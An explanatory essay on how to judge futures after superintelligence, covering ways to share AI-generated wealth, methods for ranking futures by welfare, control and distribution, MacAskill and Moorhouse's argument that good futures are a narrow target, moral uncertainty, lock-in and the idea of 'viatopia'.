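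If every mind got an equal share, a digital mind could copy itself a million times overnight and claim a million shares and a million votes. A society could divide each mind's share among its copies or limit copying, but either rule would treat digital minds differently from human children, who get full rights however many siblings they have. Forethought considers giving AI systems the right to decent treatment and to payment for their work. AI systems that saved their wages would gradually acquire capital, so the first laws about their rights could affect how much humans own centuries later.

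### Ways to share

A basic income pays everyone the same regular amount. Growiec and his colleagues find that it doesn't reduce inequality by itself, because the gap between rich and poor stays the same in dollars, though the poor person's income rises by a larger percentage. Its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. They favour funding it with a tax on capital and raising the payments as capital income grows, since a fixed sum would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy. A tax on the use of AI models could help at first but would raise little later if hardware owners collected most of the income.

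Another proposal is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in productive property instead of a payment. It could spread income as widely as a capital tax does, and would also spread ownership. The stakes would automatically rise in value with the economy, and citizens wouldn't depend on a yearly budget vote. People would have to be barred from selling their stakes, or ownership would soon be concentrated in a few hands again. The Foresight Institute has proposed a version in which national and regional funds own part of the data centres, robots and automated factories and pay dividends to citizens.

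Owners can avoid capital taxes by moving their capital. When returns are 5% a year, an investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country needs about a decade to build up twice as much there as in a high-tax one. When returns are 100%, it takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would need worldwide cooperation. Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as their labor still matters, because less investment means lower wages. If Albrecht is right about the transition and Trammell and Patel are right about its end, governments should spread ownership early and save the heaviest taxes for later, although owners might be too powerful to tax by then.

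Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. The promise has a low expected cost when the company makes it, because such profits are unlikely. Even a large payout may be small per person. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, a company earns $3 trillion, and it has pledged half of everything above 1% of world output. It would owe $900 billion, or about $110 for each person on Earth. A much larger windfall would do more, but a company that rich might be able to ignore the contract or reinvest so heavily that it never reported a profit, and it would keep its power even if it paid in full.

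Pledges between rivals could cover power as well as money. Forethought suggests that the United States might promise to share the benefits of superintelligence and respect China's sovereignty, in return for China letting the United States go first. It argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The expected share is the same either way, so this is true only for people who value the last fifth less than the earlier ones. Most citizens probably do, because a small part of the pie would cover their needs. A leader who wants to dominate the other side, or who cares about filling galaxies, might not.

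The best time to make such pledges is before anyone knows who will win, because each side might still need the other's generosity. Someone must also be able to enforce them afterwards. Chip suppliers could insist on a share, but only until the leader can make everything itself.

Forethought also recommends that major new agreements expire unless the parties renew them, since nobody yet knows how to divide space or what digital minds deserve. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, and this helped persuade other countries to join the American-led project. Expiry suits rules that people may want to improve, but it is dangerous for a promise to share, because the stronger party may no longer need anyone's consent by the time the promise is up for renewal.

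## Combining the criteria into a ranking

Benevolent AI rule does well on welfare and badly on control, while a future without superintelligence may do the reverse. To rank whole futures, people have to decide how much of one good makes up for a lack of another, or whether any amount can.

### Five methods and one example

Suppose each future gets a score from 0 to 1 for welfare, control and distribution. Control means how far people in general can steer what happens. In an invented example, shared abundance scores 0.7 for welfare, 0.9 for control and 0.8 for distribution, while benevolent AI rule scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8.

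The least controversial way to rank futures is by dominance. One future dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This doesn't require weighting the criteria, but it often leaves two futures unranked. It does so here, because AI rule is better for welfare and worse for control.

A weighted sum always produces a ranking. People choose weights that add up to 1, multiply each score by its weight, and add the results. With equal weights, shared abundance gets 0.80 and AI rule 0.60. With weights of 0.8 for welfare and 0.1 for each of the others, shared abundance gets 0.73 and AI rule 0.81. AI rule scores 0.2 higher on welfare and 0.8 lower on control, so it ranks higher whenever welfare has more than four times the weight of control, and anyone who prefers it on these scores has to defend that ratio.

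Multiplying the three scores gives 0.50 for shared abundance and 0.07 for AI rule. Multiplying suits goods that depend on one another, like the parts of a car, where a superb engine doesn't make up for missing wheels. If the scores were added instead, enough welfare could make up for any loss of control.

Minimum thresholds rule out any future that scores too low on even one criterion. If the minimum is 0.3, AI rule fails on control, however happy people are. This fits the idea that people have rights nobody may trade away. But a future that scores 0.29 fails while a very similar one that scores 0.31 passes. People also need another method to rank the futures that pass.

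Strict priority works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match. Someone who puts control first would consider welfare only when futures score equally on control. Bostrom's best-known rule for choosing policies has a similar form: maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. If one plan had a 90.1% chance of avoiding catastrophe and led to a drab future, and another had a 90% chance and led to a splendid one, someone following the rule would choose the first. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb. It is less harsh than it sounds, because he also counted a permanently dismal future as a catastrophe.

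### The seven test cases

The next table extends the example to all seven cases. The scores are invented, and the successors' welfare score assumes that digital minds are conscious and that their welfare counts.

| Test case | Welfare, control, distribution | Equal weights | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Product | At least 0.3 on each | Rank if control comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared abundance | 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.504 | Yes | 1 |
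| 2. Benevolent AI rule | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.072 | No | 4 |
| 3. Rule by a few | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.018 | No | 3 |
| 4. Gradual loss of influence | 0.6, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.024 | No | 5 |
| 5. Flourishing successors | 1.0, 0, 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0 | No | 6 |
| 6. No superintelligence | 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.112 | Yes | 2 |
| 7. Extinction without successors | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 7 |

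Bostrom's rule doesn't require scores, but it sorts these cases only into catastrophes and non-catastrophes, and several don't clearly belong to either group.

No method ranks shared abundance below rule by a few, gradual loss of influence or no superintelligence, because it dominates all three. Benevolent AI rule likewise dominates gradual loss of influence, because humans have equally little control in both but live better under the AI. No outcome ranks below extinction without successors, though multiplying the scores ties it with flourishing successors.

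Most of the disputed comparisons do reverse. The successors rank first when welfare has most of the weight, but joint last when the scores are multiplied. If digital minds didn't count, the successors' welfare score would be zero, and their total in the fourth column would fall from 0.87 to 0.07. The outcome with no superintelligence ranks second when the scores are multiplied and second to last when the weights favour welfare. Rule by a few ranks above AI rule only if control comes first, because it leaves at least some humans in charge.

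Even the stable results depend on the scores. Someone who thinks people need real problems to solve might give the future without superintelligence 0.8 for welfare, and shared abundance would no longer dominate it.

The ranking can also depend on where each scale puts zero. Adding 0.1 to every score for control doesn't change the order under a weighted sum, because every total rises by the same amount. Under the product, it lifts benevolent AI rule above no superintelligence and moves the successors from joint last to fourth. Multiplying therefore requires a definition of true zero for each criterion. For welfare, zero could mean a world with as much good as bad, but worse worlds would then need negative scores. Two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a miserable tyranny could rank above a dull world.

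### MacAskill's case for aiming higher

In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a future could avoid every obvious disaster and still lose most of its possible value. He wrote two of the central essays with Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at Forethought.

He starts by multiplying the chance that humanity survives this century by how good the future would be if it did. Survival means avoiding both extinction and permanent loss of power. Suppose the chance is 80% and the surviving future would on average be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 2 percentage points of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 points, 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

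The case for such a low figure has four steps:

1. The value of the future depends on many separate things, and failing at one can ruin the result.
2. Only a narrow range of futures is therefore close to the best.
3. Most plausible moral views imply that the target is this narrow.
4. People probably won't all come to aim at it, and trade between those who do and those who don't may not be enough.

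MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the first step with a "common-sense utopia", where a hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with no war and very little suffering. Its population could still be far too small, if more happy lives make the world better. Its citizens might own digital minds as property, and might have banned the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs today. They might not notice these flaws, just as people in earlier societies often saw nothing wrong with slavery. Today, cosmopolitans, environmentalists, socialists and religious conservatives can each point to something they regard as a moral catastrophe.

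Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them scores 0.48. By my calculation, only about 1.6% of futures reach even half that value.

The result depends on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be good at dividing up space and at noticing its own mistakes. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the average product would be 0.17, more than five times as high, and about 13% of futures would score above 0.5. Real factors are probably partly correlated. The number of factors is also unknown, and each additional independent factor halves the average.

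### Which moral views make the target narrow

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. They count a future as having half that value if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They then ask what different moral views would require.

| How value depends on resources | What a mostly great future requires | Narrow target? |
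|---|---|---|
| It grows in proportion to them, without limit | Most of the reachable universe, put to nearly the best use | Yes |
| The value of the whole universe has a ceiling | Much the same | Yes |
| Humanity's contribution has a ceiling, and good and bad things count separately | Almost nothing bad | Yes |
| Humanity's contribution has a ceiling, and bad things cancel good ones first | More good than bad, by a modest amount | No |

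In the first row, a perfect civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. The second row gives a similar result because the universe is probably so large that humanity's share of its total value is tiny. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so value still grows roughly in proportion to what humanity adds.

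The third row is stricter than it seems. One happy solar system could take humanity halfway to the ceiling for good things, but one unhappy solar system could take it halfway to the floor for bad ones. If people settled 10²² stars and one part in 10²² of what they did was bad, the bad things would add up to a whole solar system's worth, and the future would no longer be mostly great.

Only the view in the last row gives a wide target, and it has a strange consequence. On this view, a future with a million galaxies of misery and exactly enough happiness elsewhere to cancel it would be no better than extinction, but adding one pleasant solar system would make it mostly great.

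This survey is useful, but it covers only views on which every future can be given a numerical value. As MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, it leaves out the view that a world of happy humans and a world of happy machines can't be compared. The narrow views also have an implication that many people will reject. If common-sense utopia has less than half the value of the best future, then a 60% chance of a near-best future with a 40% chance of extinction is better than certain common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that an outcome can be worth hoping for even if it would be wrong to gamble with other people's lives to get it. That answers the worry about recklessness, but not the doubt about whether a wonderful world has so little of the available value. On Jones's welfare curve with γ at 2, for example, an average person today already has six-sevenths of the greatest possible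 welfare per year.

### Whether people would find the target anyway

Only a tiny fraction of possible animals could fly, yet flight evolved more than once. A rare kind of outcome can therefore still come about if something steers towards it. For a singularity, people would have to do the steering, by discovering what is best and wanting to bring it about.

People with different moral views already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these help with almost any aim, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but not after 100 miles. With advanced technology, someone who values pleasure and someone who values achievement could each build a world that the other would find nearly worthless.

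MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people are likely to converge on the same moral views, whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do exist, they may seem so alien that people who learn them don't care. If they don't, nothing draws people with different starting points to the same conclusion. Greater wealth might not make people more generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings.

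Trade looks more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as many happy minds as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave all the other galaxies to the minority, and each side would get nearly everything it wants. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could jointly create minds with both. Such bargains are harder when both sides want all the resources for different purposes, such as two religions that each want to fill the universe with temples to their own god.

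People who can bargain can also make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture billions of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats, and suffering counted 100 times as much as happiness, the future would be worse than nothing. Concentrated power would also make trade less useful, because people with the best values might have nothing to trade.

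MacAskill first put the expected value of a surviving future below 1% of the best feasible one, then close to 10%, and now puts it at 5–10%. Changes this large show that the figure is a considered guess. He thinks the strongest objection to his view is the difficulty of improving the distant future at all, and he claims only that improving it is in the same range of importance as preventing catastrophe. This is reasonable, because a problem 36 times as large is not a better use of effort if each year of work on it is 100 times less likely to succeed.

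### Uncertainty about which view is right

Most people aren't certain of any one moral view. They could give each view a probability and take a weighted average of the views' verdicts, much as they would with uncertain facts, but moral views don't share a unit of value.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a safe plan with a risky one. The safe plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of a near-best future and extinction. The risky plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future. The table shows each plan's value under three views, with the best future at 1 and extinction at 0. For simplicity, a near-best future has the same value as the best one, and a terrible future the same value as the worst.

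| | No limits on value | A ceiling and a floor | A ceiling but no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Safe plan | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Risky plan | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999 |

If someone thinks the three views are equally likely, the safe plan averages 0.53 and the risky plan about −333. This result comes almost entirely from the last view. But the number 1 in the first column need not stand for the same amount of value as the number 1 in the last. On both the first and last views, twice as much suffering is twice as bad, so perhaps the worst future should count as equally bad on both. In that case, every number in the first column must be multiplied by 10,000. The safe plan then averages about 167 and the risky one about 1,667.

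Another method adjusts each moral view so that the usual spread between good and bad futures is the same for all. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that this makes the plans nearly equal, with the safe one slightly ahead. They don't claim to know which method is correct. Someone can therefore be clear about the facts, the moral views and the probability of each view, and still not know which plan to choose.

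### Asking people what they want

Instead of choosing weights, researchers could ask people which future they prefer, as the Future of Life Institute has done with Tegmark's scenarios. Even perfectly honest answers might not produce a ranking. Suppose the public consists of three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid of human tyrants | Benevolent AI rule | No superintelligence | Rule by a few |
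| Afraid of AI | No superintelligence | Rule by a few | Benevolent AI rule |
| Eager for abundance, under humans if possible | Rule by a few | Benevolent AI rule | No superintelligence |

Two-thirds prefer AI rule to no superintelligence, two-thirds prefer no superintelligence to rule by a few, and two-thirds prefer rule by a few to AI rule. Whichever outcome a government chose, two-thirds would prefer another. A poll of first choices alone would show a three-way tie and hide this problem.

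Surveys of values might show whether opinions are at least moving closer together. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the World Values Survey, which finds that people in industrial and then knowledge-based economies tend to move from traditional to secular values, and from concern with survival to self-expression. They also cite a study by Jackson and Medvedev, which found that the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world on questions such as divorce and homosexuality widened over 40 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse had not vetted the study, and its result could depend on which values the researchers chose to measure. Neither the survey nor the study covers superintelligence, and even a clear trend in opinion would not show whether that opinion is right.

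### Standards for the process

People who can't agree on the best future may still agree on how to make decisions about it. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) tried to find advice that would be useful to people with very different politics. They call their method a vector field, after the mathematical idea of an arrow at every point, like the wind arrows on a weather map. They ask in which direction the prospect of superintelligence should move people from their current views, rather than prescribing one position for everyone.

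A socialist and a libertarian who disagree about how much governments should reduce inequality might still agree that some kinds of inequality would matter less after superintelligence and others more. Bostrom and colleagues exclude advice that would be self-defeating if everyone followed it. For example, superintelligence might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, but nobody would want "attack each other more" as a general policy.

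"Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach" groups its aims under four headings. Efficiency concerns how much there is to share, and allocation concerns who gets it. Population concerns which beings come to exist, including digital minds, and process concerns how people make decisions.

Besides wealth, efficiency includes using the new technology soon enough for people now alive to benefit, putting enough careful work into safety, and avoiding turbulence and failures of cooperation. For instance, companies racing to build superintelligence may each skip tests that they would all like everyone to run. Countries that protect digital workers might lose business to countries that don't. Someone might also discover a cheap weapon that could destroy humanity, and preventing its use might require unprecedented surveillance and restraint.

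These aims can conflict with one another and with the criteria in the table. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it could be worth favouring a path that gives one actor enough power to stabilize the world in an emergency. That might prevent extinction, but it could also lead to rule by a few. The aims are a set of directions, with no rule for how much of one to give up for another. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* also describes its list as incomplete, without making clear how many of the important aims it contains.

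Legitimacy is a further criterion. A decision is legitimate if the people it binds have good reason to accept it even when they would have chosen differently. Two worlds could score the same on welfare, control and distribution even though one began with a fair vote and the other with a coup whose leaders later gave up power. Many people would think the second world worse, or at least that nobody had a right to bring it about that way. MacAskill leaves open whether a great future has to come from a just process. Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want a just process, because people who had no say are more likely to resist or start a rival project.

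Fair procedures can still differ greatly in their results. A majority could ban something that does the majority no harm and that a minority values above everything else. Results can also depend on when people decide. People who are still fairly poor might settle for a comfortable life and let others decide about the galaxies, but once they are rich they might want galaxies as well. They also don't know yet what they would value after long reflection, so they may find it easier to agree on a fair way of deciding now than after they learn who would lose.

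### Lock-in and reversibility

Most procedures let people change their minds later, but some decisions about superintelligence might be permanent. MacAskill uses a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was truly uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. If one country's victory in a race for superintelligence settled which values would guide the future, that would be a lock-in even if the country's government later changed many times.

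AI could make a regime permanent, even though every past empire has ended. Rulers have lost control because they died, their heirs wanted different things, or officials stopped following their plans. AI systems that never aged or changed their aims could remove all these causes. A ruler with a large enough lead would have no foreign enemies to fear, and once scientists had discovered nearly everything, no new invention would upset the order. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then stays in one slot. He estimates that about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value, measured as variance, will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

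Reversibility can change which future people should choose first. Citizens living in shared abundance could later vote to hand power to a benevolent AI, but people under an irrevocable AI ruler could not vote to take it back. Someone who thinks AI rule is slightly better, but isn't sure, therefore has a reason to start with shared abundance. A future without superintelligence has the same advantage, as long as people remain able to build it later.

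The advantage is smaller if a good world that can change is likely to change for the worse. For example, a world of shared abundance might come to be ruled by a few, and their rule might then last forever.

Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. If digital minds thought a thousand times as fast as people, 19 calendar years would be 19,000 years of their experience. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. This would keep fast minds from spending thousands of years of experience under laws that nobody had reviewed.

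### Choosing without a final ranking

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life, which puts them in a good position to choose.

MacAskill's provisional list of viatopia's features includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. People would keep many futures possible, think carefully about their values, and make decisions in ways that let better arguments win. These features are close to what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want. The long reflection, which MacAskill developed with Toby Ord, is one form of viatopia.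 In it, humanity would first make itself safe and then debate what a good future is before doing anything irreversible.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose a final destination, which their descendants usually find horrifying. Others solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. A commenter on the essay asked when this second approach and viatopia would recommend different things, since both favour health, wealth and safety. They would plausibly differ over a treaty that ended a dangerous arms race by permanently dividing space between two governments, because it would solve the urgent problem but close off most possible futures.

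The same commenter thought markets might be enough, with competition laws and taxes to correct their failures. Another replied that a perfectly efficient market guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. A world in which one person has everything and eight billion are miserable can meet that condition. The first commenter agreed that redistribution would be essential, so the proposal can't begin until the question of distribution is answered.

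*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* identifies two assumptions behind this kind of plan. What people learn by waiting has to be worth more than what they lose by delaying, and the institutions that keep options open must not become a new form of lock-in. A simple example shows how the first could fail. Suppose humanity must choose between two permanent futures, and the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.2. If people choose now, they have an even chance of being right, so the choice is worth 0.6 on average. If a century of reflection raised their chance to 80%, the choice would be worth 0.84. Waiting is then better unless the century carries more than about a 29% risk of a disaster that leaves them with nothing.

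People whom superintelligence might have saved would also die during a delay, but a long reflection doesn't have to hold back medicine. People could use AI to cure diseases and end poverty while they put off decisions about distant galaxies. The loss would then mostly be unused starlight, and Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" argues that such a loss is tiny compared with the benefit of even a small reduction in existential risk.

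The hardest choices come before any such society exists. Its members could spend centuries deciding what to do with the galaxies, but people have to decide much sooner how fast to develop superintelligence, what aims to give it and who may give it orders. MacAskill asks whether to speed up AI for cures and wealth or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. People can use his list of conditions to recognize a good position once they are in it, but not to decide how much risk to take to get there.
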